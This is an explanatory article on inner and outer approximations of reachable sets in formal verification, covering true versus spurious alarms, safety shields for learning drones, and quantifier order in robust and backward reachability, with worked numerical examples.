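# Inner approximations as proof that unsafe or goal states can be reached

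## Reachable sets, alarms and shields

Reachability analysis is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as its designers require. It computes the states that a system can reach from a given set of starting states, and engineers apply it to systems whose failures cause harm, such as automated cars and power grids. An exact answer is rarely possible, so the result is usually an approximation. An outer approximation contains every state that the system can reach, and usually some that it cannot. An inner approximation contains only states that the system can reach. Most work in the field concerns outer approximations, because they can prove that a system is safe. Inner approximations are used to prove that a system can reach a dangerous or desired state.

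### Systems and their reachable sets

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to a rule. Its state is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. For a small drone this might be three coordinates for position and three for velocity. The rule is often a differential equation,

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),

where x is the state and f gives its rate of change. The control input u is whatever the controller can set, such as the drone's thrust and tilt. The disturbance w comes from the environment, for instance as wind. Wetzlinger (2024), in *Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis*, traces the uncertainty in such models to two causes: no equation captures a real machine completely, and measurements have finite precision. The analysis therefore works with sets of possible values. The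 start lies somewhere in an initial set, and u and w may take any value within fixed bounds at every moment.

An initial state, a control signal and a disturbance signal determine a single trajectory. The reachable set at time t, R(t), contains every state that some possible trajectory occupies at that time. The reachable set over a span of time is the union of R(t) over that span. Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, calls R(t) a reach set and the union a reach tube, though usage varies among authors.

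In one of Mitchell's examples, a point in the plane moves to the right at speed 1, while an input u between −1 and 1 sets its vertical velocity. It starts anywhere in the box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. After t seconds it has moved t units to the right and at most t units up or down, so R(t) is the box t ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 + t, −2 − t ≤ x₂ ≤ 2 + t. Over the first three seconds, these boxes cover a region that is 4 units tall at its left edge, widens to 10 units at x₁ = 3, and stays that tall until x₁ = 5.

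This is forward reachability, which begins with the initial set and follows trajectories forward in time. Backward reachability begins with a target and follows trajectories back to find the states from which the system can reach it. If the target is the box 5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 7, −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2, the states from which the point can be in it three seconds later fill the box 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4, −5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5. That box touches the initial set along the line x₁ = 2, so some starting points can reach the target within three seconds. If u is a gust of wind, a collision can't be ruled out, but if u is a steering command, the controller can pass above or below the target from every starting point.

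### Outer and inner approximations

Few systems are as easy to analyze as this one. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, note that for many types of system, whether a state is reachable is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle the question in a finite number of steps for every system of that type. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, state that the problem is undecidable even for systems with three or more state variables that move at constant velocity within each of several regions and change velocity only at the borders between them. It is also undecidable, they write, for nonlinear equations without any switching. For linear equations over a limited time, the problem is decidable provided that Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, holds. But a procedure that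 answers yes or no about one target does not describe the whole reachable set, and Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, write that exact reachable sets can be computed only in rare special cases.

A single simulated trajectory that enters an unsafe state disproves safety, but simulation cannot prove safety because it always leaves infinitely many trajectories unexamined. Chen and Sankaranarayanan ran 5,000 random simulations of a small system with four modes of operation, and only 6 reached one particular mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

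Verifiers therefore compute sets that stand in a guaranteed relation to the reachable set R. If O is an outer approximation and I an inner one, then

I ⊆ R ⊆ O.

Many authors call O an "over-approximation" and I an "under-approximation". Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám's *Under-approximate Flowpipes for Non-linear Continuous Systems* describes the states in O as ones that "may" be reachable and those in I as ones that "must" be. "Must" here means that some trajectory certainly reaches the state, not that every trajectory does.

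The most common way to compute O is set propagation. The algorithm cuts the time span into short steps and encloses all trajectories during the first step in a simple shape, such as a polytope. It then moves the shape forward according to the dynamics, one step at a time. A straight-sided shape around a curved bundle of trajectories includes some states that no trajectory reaches. If the equation is nonlinear, the algorithm replaces it with a linear one and enlarges the shape enough to cover the difference. Some of the error from one step also carries into the next, where it can grow. The method ensures that these errors can only enlarge O, so O still contains every reachable state.

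In Mitchell's example, the crudest outer approximation of the region swept out in three seconds is a single box, 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 5, −5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5. The point cannot reach the upper left corner of this box, because x₂ takes three seconds to climb from 2 to 5, and by then the point has moved three units to the right. R(3), the box 3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 5, −5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5, is an inner approximation of the same region, since the point can reach every state in it.

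### Alarms

To check safety, the engineer specifies an unsafe set, the states that the system must never enter. If O contains no unsafe states, then neither does R, and the model is safe for the time span in question. *Power System CBFs* (2026), which applies this test to a model of a power system, calls the resulting certificate "sound and one-sided". Verifiers compute O because this test is sound. I has also been neglected because inner approximations are hard to compute, according to Chen and colleagues, who found very little work on them.

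When O meets the unsafe set in a one-sided test, the verifier raises an alarm, which may be true or spurious. If we add two obstacles to the plane of Mitchell's example, one at 4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 5, 4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5 and the other at 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5, both overlap the large box and set off an alarm. The first alarm is true, because a point that starts at (1.5, 1.5) and moves upward at full speed is at (4.5, 4.5) after three seconds. The second is spurious, because the point cannot rise above x₂ = 3 before passing x₁ = 1. A verifier that has computed only the large box gives the same output in both cases.

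Program analysis has the same difficulty, usually called false alarms. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation*, illustrates it with a shopping bill. Four prices, each rounded up to a multiple of ten dollars, add up to $90, although the true total is $75.60. A shopper with $80 who checked only the rounded sum would put something back unnecessarily. Rounding up is still the right policy for someone who must never overspend. A program analyser follows a similar policy and returns either "yes" or "unknown".

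Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe two versions of an algorithm that controls an insulin pump for patients with type 1 diabetes. For one version, the computed range of blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours, which proves the bound within the model. For the other, the analysis could not prove the bound. That version may let glucose rise above 260 mg/dl, or its computed range may just be too wide, and the outer approximation alone is not enough to tell which.

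The algorithm in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) tries smaller time steps when a safety check fails, and reports failed verification if the check still fails at the smallest step available. This result depends on the list of permitted steps as well as on the system. It would be easier to interpret if the user knew how far O lies from R, but Wetzlinger and colleagues point out that common tools leave this distance unknown, which results in spurious counterexamples.

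### Shields

Outer approximations are also used inside running machines, where no engineer is at hand to investigate an alarm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a drone that must deliver a package in a city without hitting anything. The drone learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. Because trial and error among buildings is dangerous, the designers add a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a collision. Some shields give the drone a list of safe actions to choose from, while others let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

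A shield has to look ahead. In the drone example, the city is a grid of cells, and the wind may push the drone off course. From one cell beside a building, the drone can fly only north or east, and the wind can carry it into the wall either way. That cell is dangerous even though the drone has not yet hit anything. Working backward from the buildings, the computation marks every cell from which the wind can force a collision in one step, then every cell from which the wind can force the drone into a marked cell, and continues until it finds no new ones. The shield permits only actions that keep the drone out of all marked cells, whatever the wind does.

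Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ask for "minimum interference" as well as safety, meaning that a shield should forbid an action only if it could endanger safe behaviour. But that decision is based on the shield's model of the surroundings, which they require to be conservative, so that it covers everything the real environment might do. A shield that interferes as little as its model allows can therefore still block many harmless actions. Suppose the model overestimates how far the wind can push the drone. The computed set of positions may then overlap the walls of a street that is actually wide enough to fly through, and the shield will keep the drone out. If that street is the only way to the customer, the drone can't deliver the package.

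A loose estimate of the forward reachable set can make a shield reject actions unnecessarily. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small quadrotor flew through a narrowing canyon in a laboratory while its learned controller was still in training. The shield accepted an action only if the resulting forward reachable set missed the walls and the drone could still return to its current state. Otherwise a conventional controller took over. With fixed worst-case bounds on the air disturbance, the shield accepted about 25% of the learned controller's actions in the canyon, averaged over the places the drone visited. With bounds estimated from recent flight data, it accepted about 63%. The looseness here came from the assumed disturbance rather than from crude set computation, but either kind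 can keep the agent from taking safe actions. The tighter bounds are also riskier, because the estimate assumes a well-behaved disturbance and would not cover someone abruptly pushing the drone in flight.

Those figures measure refusals, and the conventional controller kept the drone on its route in both conditions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) relates refusals to task performance by comparing three designs of safety filter, another name for a shield, for robots that rely on a learned, compressed model of the world. Compression can put a safe move and an unsafe one into the same cell, so the filter can refuse the unsafe move only by refusing both. The design with the least such overlap refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

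In verification, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a drone hitting a building. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the drone delivering its package. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues count "must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, since after 30 minutes the failure is final. Shields typically enforce safety properties, which alone don't ensure that the package is delivered, because a drone that never takes off also avoids every collision.

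A safety proof can leave an engineer with two unanswered questions. One is whether an alarm is real. The other is whether a shielded drone that keeps turning back can still do its task with the actions the shield allows. Answering yes requires proof that the system can reach an unsafe state in the first case, or a goal state in the second. An outer approximation can supply that proof if it lies entirely inside the set of unsafe or goal states. Usually it only overlaps that set, and the overlap may contain only states that the system can never reach.

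## What an inner approximation proves about an alarm

If an inner approximation I overlaps the unsafe set, the alarm is true. In Mitchell's example, the obstacle at 4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 5, 4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5 lies inside the inner approximation R(3), so the point can hit it.

### The inference

If an inner approximation I of the reachable set at some time t shares at least one state with the unsafe set L, the system can violate its safety requirement. By definition, for every state in I, some allowed initial state and allowed input signal produce a trajectory that is at that state at time t. This holds for the shared state, which is unsafe. It does not prove that anyone would choose that input.

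The argument needs only one state that both sets share, so the inner approximation I can be much smaller than the reachable set and still prove an alarm true. But every state in I must be reachable, and every state in L must be harmful. Engineers often enlarge an obstacle by a safety margin before they check for collisions. If I overlaps only that margin, the system can come too close to the obstacle, but the overlap does not prove that a collision is possible.

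An intersection at one moment is also enough to prove that L can be reached, so a verifier can compute I at a few chosen times and stop as soon as one of these sets meets L. A safety proof has to cover every moment, since a trajectory could enter L and leave it between two checks.

### Safe, unsafe or undecided

A verifier that has computed both O and I can reach one of three verdicts. If O does not intersect L, the system is safe. If I intersects L, the alarm is true. If O intersects L but I does not, the alarm is undecided. The verdicts "safe" and "true alarm" cannot both apply, because I lies inside O, so a tool that returns both has a bug.

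Goubault and Putot (2019) state the two tests as Proposition 4.1 of *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*. For every s from 0 to t, let O(s) and I(s) be outer and inner approximations of the reachable set at time s.

- If O(s) ∩ L = ∅ for all s, the system is safe up to time t for all possible inputs.
- If I(s) ∩ L ≠ ∅ for some s, the system is unsafe up to time t for some possible inputs.

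They call these tests "semi-decision procedures". In the theory of computation, a semi-decision procedure for a property eventually answers yes whenever the property holds, and may run forever when it does not. The tests in the proposition guarantee less, because for a given O and I each one either answers correctly or gives no answer. The safety test can fail on a safe system if O is too wide, and the test for a violation can fail on an unsafe system if I is too small.

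Their example is a car whose controller steers it toward a target position at x = 1. The car's initial position and velocity and two controller settings are uncertain within narrow ranges. When the unsafe set is x ≥ 1, the outer approximation O does not intersect it, so the car never reaches the target, whatever the settings. When the unsafe set is x ≥ 0.95 during the first four seconds, the inner approximation I intersects it, so some combination of start and settings brings the car within 0.05 of the target in that time.

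*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Reachability Analysis with Support Functions* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2023) turns the tests into comparisons between numbers for linear systems. Suppose a weighted sum of the state variables must never exceed a limit. The algorithm computes an upper and a lower bound on the largest value this sum can take. The system is safe if the upper bound is within the limit, and unsafe if the lower bound exceeds it. If the limit falls between the bounds, the algorithm repeats the computation with a smaller time step.

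The same division works for whole regions of states. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, cover the state space with a grid and look for the cells from which a controller can reach a target safely. They define a number that is positive at exactly the states where the controller can do this, and compute bounds on it for each cell. A positive lower bound proves that the controller can succeed from every state in the cell. An upper bound of zero or less proves that it cannot succeed from any state in the cell, though the method provides upper bounds only if the controller has finitely many inputs to choose from. The remaining cells stay unclassified.

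### When an outer approximation is enough

If all of O lies inside a set at some instant, O also proves that the system reaches the set, because every trajectory is then in O and therefore in the set. Goubault and Putot call this "a strong condition" when discussing target sets, and propose overlap with I as a weaker one.

A more accurate O would often not help. In Mitchell's example, the reachable set at any moment is a box 2 units wide and at least 4 units tall, while the obstacle measures 1 by 1, so even the exact reachable set never fits inside the obstacle, although the point can hit it. O can fit inside the obstacle only if all trajectories collide with it at once, whereas I can overlap it when only one does.

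Containment is the appropriate test when designers want every trajectory to arrive. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) study systems controlled by a neural network and subject to disturbances from the environment. They require that each initial state has a time step at which every state the system could occupy is a goal state. They say a state "must" reach a set if all its possible trajectories are in the set after a given number of steps. Chen and colleagues use "must" when only one trajectory has to reach the set, so the word alone doesn't show which kind of proof an author means.

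### A worked example

Goubault and Putot illustrate how to compute I using the function y = x² − x, where x can be any number from 2 to 3. Here x stands for an uncertain initial value and y for the resulting state. As x increases from 2 to 3, y increases from 2 to 6, so the reachable set is the interval [2, 6]. For a complicated system, nobody can find the reachable set this directly, so a verifier has to work with bounds.

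The crudest method is plain interval arithmetic, which replaces each quantity with its range. Since x lies in [2, 3] and x² lies in [4, 9], the difference x² − x lies in [4 − 3, 9 − 2] = [1, 7]. This outer approximation is too wide because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent. To get y = 1, x would have to be 2 in the first term and 3 in the second.

A better method starts from the midpoint, x = 2.5, where y = 3.75. The slope of the function is 2x − 1, which lies between 3 and 5 for the permitted values of x. By the mean value theorem, the change in y between 2.5 and any other x equals the change in x times the slope at some point in between. Since x is never more than 0.5 from the midpoint and the slope is at most 5, y is never more than 2.5 from 3.75, which gives O = [1.25, 6.25].

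The minimum slope, 3, gives I. Between x = 2.5 and x = 3 the function climbs by at least 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so y is at least 5.25 at x = 3. Between x = 2.5 and x = 2 it falls by at least 1.5, so y is at most 2.25 at x = 2. The function is continuous, so y takes every value in I = [2.25, 5.25] as x moves from 2 to 3, which means every number in I is reachable.

Goubault and Putot, in *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*, prove the general rule in this way. For a function of one variable, let c be the midpoint, r the distance from the midpoint to either end, and m and M the smallest and largest steepness (the slope without its sign). Then

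[f(c) − mr, f(c) + mr] ⊆ range of f ⊆ [f(c) − Mr, f(c) + Mr].

The left-hand inclusion depends on x being able to take every value in its interval. If x were a switch with only the settings 2 and 3, the reachable set would contain only 2 and 6, so no number in [2.25, 5.25] would be reachable.

The following table applies the sets to four possible unsafe sets.

| Unsafe set | Plain interval [1, 7] | O = [1.25, 6.25] | I = [2.25, 5.25] | Verdict from O and I | Exact answer |
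|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 6.5 | meets | misses | misses | safe | unreachable |
| y ≥ 6.1 | meets | meets | misses | undecided | unreachable |
| y ≥ 5.5 | meets | meets | misses | undecided | reachable |
| y ≥ 5 | meets | meets | meets | true alarm | reachable |

For y ≥ 6.5, plain interval arithmetic raises an alarm, and the tighter O shows that it is spurious. For y ≥ 5, the inner approximation I proves the alarm true, since some x gives a y between 5 and 5.25. The cases y ≥ 6.1 and y ≥ 5.5 differ only in the last column, which a verifier does not have. Any threshold above 5.25 and up to 6.25 leaves the alarm undecided. The alarm is true for thresholds up to 6 and spurious above 6, so it is true in most of the undecided range here. Splitting [2, 3] into shorter intervals would narrow that range.

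### From a formula to a differential equation

In a dynamical system, the function to analyze takes an initial state and an input and returns the state at time t. There is usually no formula for this function, but Goubault and Putot's method needs only an enclosure of one central trajectory, used in place of f(c), and bounds on how strongly the state at time t responds to each initial value and input, used in place of the slope. These responses follow their own differential equation, so the usual outer methods can bound them too.

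The method builds an inner approximation out of outer ones. Loose enclosures make I smaller, but it still contains only reachable states. Errors in I do not build up from one time step to the next, because the method derives each I afresh from the enclosures. To show that some input leads to a state, the verifier need only consider inputs that stay constant over each short interval. Leaving out other permitted inputs can only make I smaller, though it would make an outer approximation unsound.

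Computing the inner approximation I can take much longer than computing the outer approximation O alone. For a model of a small quadrotor with 14 state variables, Goubault and Putot computed an outer approximation for five seconds of flight in 6.3 seconds, but computing both approximations took 996 seconds.

Chen and colleagues compute I differently. They follow the dynamics backward in time to find a region that contains the whole boundary of the reachable set. They then look for a connected set (one in a single piece) that avoids this region and contains at least one reachable state. This set lies entirely inside the reachable set, because a connected set with points both inside and outside would have to cross the boundary. They must check that the set is connected, because a set in two pieces could have one piece inside the reachable set and the other outside.

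Goubault and Putot compared their later version with this method on the Brusselator, a model of a chemical reaction with two state variables. Their analysis took 1.26 seconds, against a reported 89 seconds for Chen and colleagues. But the minimum ratio of their inner approximation's width to O's was 27.7%, compared with 55% for Chen and colleagues. The faster method would therefore probably leave more alarms undecided.

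### Why separate intervals do not make an inner box

Most systems have several state variables, and the rule above handles them one at a time. Combining the resulting intervals into a box is correct for outer approximations, because if every reachable state has its first coordinate in one interval and its second in another, every reachable state is in the box.

Combining inner approximations of each coordinate into a box is a mistake, because the box can contain unreachable states. Suppose that one lever opens two valves together, so that both are open by the same fraction t, where t can be anything from 0 to 1. The reachable states are the points (t, t), the diagonal of a square. Each valve can take any position in [0, 1], so [0, 1] is a correct inner approximation for each coordinate. The box made from the two intervals is the whole square, which includes the unreachable point (0, 1), where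 one valve is shut and the other is fully open. If that state were unsafe, a verifier using the box would report a spurious alarm as true.

Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, ran into this problem with a vehicle that drives at constant speed and steers slightly left or right. They used Mathematica to compute the positions and headings that the vehicle can reach despite a disturbance. Mathematica could not solve the full problem in the time allowed, so they queried the two position coordinates and the heading separately. The outer and inner queries returned the same intervals to within 0.00001. Together, the outer intervals form a valid outer approximation, but the inner intervals do not establish an inner approximation, because each query may rely on a different start or steering input.

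An interval for one coordinate is still good evidence if the unsafe set restricts only that coordinate. Goubault and Putot, in *Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*, give an example with two state variables and a neural-network controller, where the only safety requirement is that x₁ stay below 1. The outer approximation raises an alarm, and the inner one proves it true. In simulations, the reachable states close in on a curve, much like the diagonal, so a joint inner approximation of both variables is hard to find.

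Combining an inner interval for one variable with outer intervals for the others is also valid. For the quadrotor, Goubault and Putot used an inner interval to show that some trajectory reaches a roll angle of 5 degrees within five seconds. They used an outer interval to show that no trajectory exceeds a pitch angle of 0.15 degrees in that time. The trajectory that reaches 5 degrees of roll therefore also keeps its pitch within 0.15 degrees.

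To obtain a true inner box, each input has to serve only one coordinate. Goubault and Putot demonstrate this with a function that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.9 and 1.1, and two outputs:

y₁ = 5x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4,  y₂ = x₁² + 5x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4.

At the midpoint (1, 1), both outputs are 0. The slope of y₁ with respect to x₁ is at least 6.8, and x₁ can move 0.1 either way, so the inner interval for y₁ alone is [−0.68, 0.68]. By symmetry, y₂ has the same interval. For every point in a box to be reachable, x₁ must be able to bring y₁ to any value in its interval whatever x₂ is, and x₂ must be able to do the same for y₂ whatever x₁ is. Since x₂ can shift y₁ by up to 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, the interval for y₁ shrinks to [−0.64, 0.64], and the interval for y₂ shrinks equally.

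The right choice of each input now depends on the other, so we need to show that a single pair (x₁, x₂) can give both target values. For any targets y₁ and y₂ in the interval, each x₂ has a matching x₁ that gives the right y₁, and each x₁ has a matching x₂ that gives the right y₂. Replacing the pair (x₁, x₂) with these two matching values maps the square of permitted inputs continuously into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a map leaves at least one pair unchanged. That pair gives both target values, so every point of the box [−0.64, 0.64] × [−0.64, 0.64] is reachable.

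The two valves share one lever, and the method cannot use it for both coordinates, so it finds no box with any area. No such box exists, because the diagonal has no area. *General inner approximation of vector-valued functions* (2013) states that its method can produce an inner approximation for at most r outputs together, where r is the rank of the matrix of slopes. The rank is the number of independent directions in which small changes of the inputs can move the outputs, and for the valves it is 1.

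A related mistake, which Wetzlinger and colleagues warn against, is to build an inner approximation from the reachable set's limits in each direction. If the reachable set is a disc of radius 1, it extends 1 unit to the left, right, top and bottom, but the square with those limits has corners in the slanted directions that lie outside the disc. They instead find reachable states that lie far out in each direction and take their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. For the disc, this gives a diamond that fits inside. Taking the convex hull is valid at a single moment for the linear systems they study, because the reachable set is then convex. It can fail over a span of time. For example, if a point moves around a circle, the convex hull of its positions includes the circle's interior, which the point never enters.

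### Empty sets and missed unsafe states

If I and L do not intersect, the system may still be unsafe, as in the case y ≥ 5.5. The empty set contains no unreachable states, so it is an inner approximation of every reachable set. It also intersects no unsafe set, so if an empty intersection proved safety, every system would be safe.

The slope method often produces a very small I when the function changes direction. For y = x² with x between −1 and 1, the slope is zero at the midpoint, so m = 0 and the rule gives the single point y = 0. The reachable set is [0, 1], so the system can reach an unsafe set y ≥ 0.9 even though that set is far from I.

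The interval I can also be empty because the verifier has only loose bounds on f(c), the value at the midpoint. Suppose f(c) is between 3 and 4.5, and mr is 0.5. To guarantee that a value is reachable for any f(c) in that range, the verifier must use the highest possible lower end, 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, and the lowest possible upper end, 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. No number is both at least 4 and at most 3.5, so I is empty. If a programmer mistook the reversed ends for a formatting error and swapped them, the result would be [3.5, 4], which may contain unreachable states.

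In the car example, Goubault and Putot also computed a smaller inner approximation, of the states that the car can reach for every value of one controller setting. It does not overlap the unsafe set x ≥ 0.95. They conclude only that they cannot prove that the car reaches the unsafe set for every value of that setting. To rule out that possibility, they would need an outer approximation of the same states that does not overlap the unsafe set.

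## Unsafe states and goal states need different kinds of reachability

An alarm is true if at least one combination of starting state, control input and disturbance leads to an unsafe state, even if that combination is unlikely. For example, a drone may hit a wall only if it steers badly just as a gust pushes it toward the wall, but the alarm is still true if the model allows both. Proving that the drone can deliver its package requires more, because the proof must hold from the drone's actual starting position and in all the wind the model allows. The drone can choose its control inputs but not the wind, so a plan that works only in calm air is not enough.

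Logical notation makes the difference exact. The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every". Let φ(t; x₀, u, w) be the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x₀ under the control signal u and the disturbance signal w. An alarm is true if

∃x₀ ∃u ∃w ∃t: φ(t; x₀, u, w) is an unsafe state.

An agent can reach its goal from a given start x₀ if

∃u ∀w ∃t: φ(t; x₀, u, w) is a goal state.

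Each choice may depend only on the choices to its left. In the second formula, the agent chooses u before it learns anything about w, while the arrival time t may depend on both. The order makes no difference in the first formula because every quantifier is ∃. But ∀w ∃u is weaker than ∃u ∀w because it lets the agent choose a different control for each disturbance.

### Maximal, minimal and robust sets

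Reachable sets also differ according to who chooses the inputs. For a system with a single input, Mitchell defines a maximal reachable set, which contains every state that the system reaches for some input, and a minimal reachable set, which contains only the states that it reaches whatever the input is. Goubault and Putot split the input into a control u and a disturbance w, and add a robust reachable set between the two. At a fixed time t, a state z belongs to

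- the maximal set if ∃w ∃u ∃x₀: z = φ(t; x₀, u, w),
- the robust set if ∀w ∃u ∃x₀: z = φ(t; x₀, u, w),
- the minimal set if ∀w ∀u ∃x₀: z = φ(t; x₀, u, w).

The maximal set is the ordinary reachable set R(t). The three are nested:

minimal ⊆ robust ⊆ maximal.

If the system can reach a state for every value of an input, it can also reach that state for some value. So letting the controller choose an input that the environment previously chose can never make the robust set smaller.

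If we add wind to Mitchell's point in the plane, its vertical velocity becomes u + w. The controller sets u between −1 and 1, the wind w lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the point starts at a height between −2 and 2. After one second, the maximal set extends up to 3.5, which the point reaches by starting at 2 and climbing at full speed with the strongest upward wind. The robust set extends up to 2.5, the greatest height the point can still reach against the strongest downward wind. The minimal set extends only to 0.5, the height the point reaches from 2 when steering and wind both push it down as hard as they can. All three sets are symmetric about zero. After more than 1⅓ seconds the minimal set is empty, because steering and wind can then shift the point further than any choice of starting height can offset.

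An inner approximation of any of these sets can confirm an alarm, because all three lie inside the maximal set, but overlap with a smaller set proves more. If an inner approximation of the robust set overlaps the unsafe set, the system can reach an unsafe state in every wind, so a designer cannot dismiss the alarm by blaming unusual weather.

Goubault and Putot's car example shows how the results can differ. The controller sets the acceleration to −Kp(x − 1) − Kd·v, where x is the position and v the velocity. Kp determines how strongly the controller pulls the car toward x = 1, and Kd how strongly it damps the motion. Both are uncertain, with Kp between 1.95 and 2.05 and Kd between 2.95 and 3.05. Goubault and Putot use an inner approximation of the maximal set to prove that the car can reach x ≥ 0.95 within four seconds. They also prove this robustly for Kd, meaning that for every Kd in its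 range, some starting state and some Kp bring the car there. They could not show the same for every Kp.

In another of their examples, a cannon behind a wall fires at two targets. The disturbance is the bullet's mass, which may vary by about a third, and the firing speed and angle can each take any value in a small range. The wall is 2 metres high, and the outer approximation passes above it, so every permitted shot clears it. The first target covers heights from 3 to 4 metres between 0.75 and 1 second after firing. It lies entirely inside the inner approximation of the robust set, so for every point in the target and every possible mass, some permitted shot hits that point. Goubault and Putot call this a sweep-avoid property, because the shots can cover the whole target while avoiding the wall. The second target moves, and the inner approximation only overlaps it. This proves that the cannon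 can hit some part of it, whatever the mass, at times between 0.3 and 1.2 seconds. The outer approximation overlaps the target until 1.35 seconds, so a hit between 1.2 and 1.35 seconds is neither proved nor ruled out.

The quadrotor example has no disturbance. The quadrotor's initial altitude and two of its initial rotation rates are uncertain, and its controller is fixed. The inner bound on roll therefore proves only that some starting state leads to a roll angle of 5 degrees. If that much roll were dangerous, the inner bound would confirm an alarm. An operator who wanted the quadrotor to roll by 5 degrees from its actual starting state could not rely on this bound, because it may be a different starting state that leads to that angle. The outer bound on pitch does apply to the operator's quadrotor, since it covers every starting state.

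### Forward sets let the start vary

The robust set does not solve the operator's problem, because ∃x₀ comes after ∀w in its definition, so the start may depend on the disturbance. Suppose a raft without an engine starts somewhere between −2 and 2 on a line, and in an hour the wind moves it by at most 1 unit in either direction. Position 0 belongs to the robust set because for every wind, some start leads to 0. If the wind moves the raft 1 unit to the right, for example, that start is −1. But no single start leads to 0 in every wind. A raft that starts at −1 ends up at −2 if the wind moves it 1 unit to the left.

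Mitchell proves that, because of the same defect, forward minimal sets cannot be used to decide whether a controller can avoid an unsafe set. In his planar example without wind, the point starts with x₁ between 0 and 2 and height x₂ between −4 and 4, and the obstacle is the box 5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 7, −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. The controller can avoid the obstacle from every start by climbing from the upper half and diving from the lower half. Yet the state (5.25, 0), inside the obstacle, belongs to the forward minimal set at 3.5 seconds, because each steering signal leads there from at least one start.

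The forward minimal set can also miss an unavoidable collision. Suppose the point starts at a height between −2 and 2, and the obstacle spans heights from −4 to 4. A point that starts at (2, 0) is bound to hit it, since it can climb or dive only 3 units before it arrives. But the forward minimal set gains no new states after two seconds, and the point needs at least three to reach the obstacle.

The outer approximation of the car's minimal set excludes x ≥ 0.95, and Goubault and Putot conclude that some values of Kp and Kd keep the car out of that region from every start. This follows because the car starts well below 0.95 and must pass through that position to get beyond it, so values that keep it from ever being exactly at 0.95 keep it out of the whole region. In general, this kind of inference is not valid, because avoiding each unsafe state might require different values.

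A proof about a particular start needs a backward reachable set, which consists of starts. For a goal set G it is

{x₀ : ∃u ∀w ∃t, φ(t; x₀, u, w) ∈ G}.

Now the starting state is fixed first, and the trajectory's final state may depend on the wind, which is fine because any goal state will do. If an inner approximation of this set contains the agent's current state, the agent can reach the goal from that state.

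The simplest case is a system with no control input and no disturbance. Each start has exactly one trajectory, so a start that can reach the target is certain to reach it. In *Bracketing backward reach sets of a dynamical system*, Le Mézo, Jaulin and Zerr cut the state space of such a system into boxes and record the openings through which trajectories can pass from one box to the next. They then enclose all the trajectories that never reach the target. Every start outside this enclosure must reach the target, and these starts form the inner approximation. It is valid even if they stop shrinking the enclosure early, whereas their outer approximation is valid only once the computation has run until nothing changes.

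In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023) study linear systems with both control inputs and disturbances. When the target is a goal, they compute an inner approximation of the set just defined, which guarantees that the controller can reach the goal from every state in the approximation. When the target is an obstacle, they look for the states from which, whatever the control input, some disturbance causes a collision. They mainly want an outer approximation of this set, because a controller has to avoid every state that might be dangerous. For collisions at a fixed time, they also compute an inner approximation, which proves that the states in it are dangerous.

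| Claim | Start | Control input | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can reach an unsafe state | some | some | some |
| No control input rules out a collision from here | given | every | some |
| The agent can reach the goal from here | given | some | every |

An inner approximation of the right set can prove any of these claims, but the sets' names don't reliably indicate which one an author has computed. Wetzlinger and Althoff describe the goal set as "maximal" even though it assumes the worst disturbance, and they list other authors who use the same words for different orders of ∃ and ∀. They name each set after its quantifiers in their own definitions.

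Many verifiers can compute backward sets by running a forward algorithm from the target with the sign of the differential equation reversed, as Goubault and Putot do. But this may be much less accurate than a forward computation. Mitchell points out that nearby trajectories in many practical systems converge over time, so numerical errors shrink in a forward computation and grow in a backward one. He estimates that the errors could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more in a short backward simulation of one electronic circuit that is easy to analyze forward. An inner approximation must exclude every state that such errors might have wrongly included, so for this circuit it would probably be empty.

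### Controls that depend on the future

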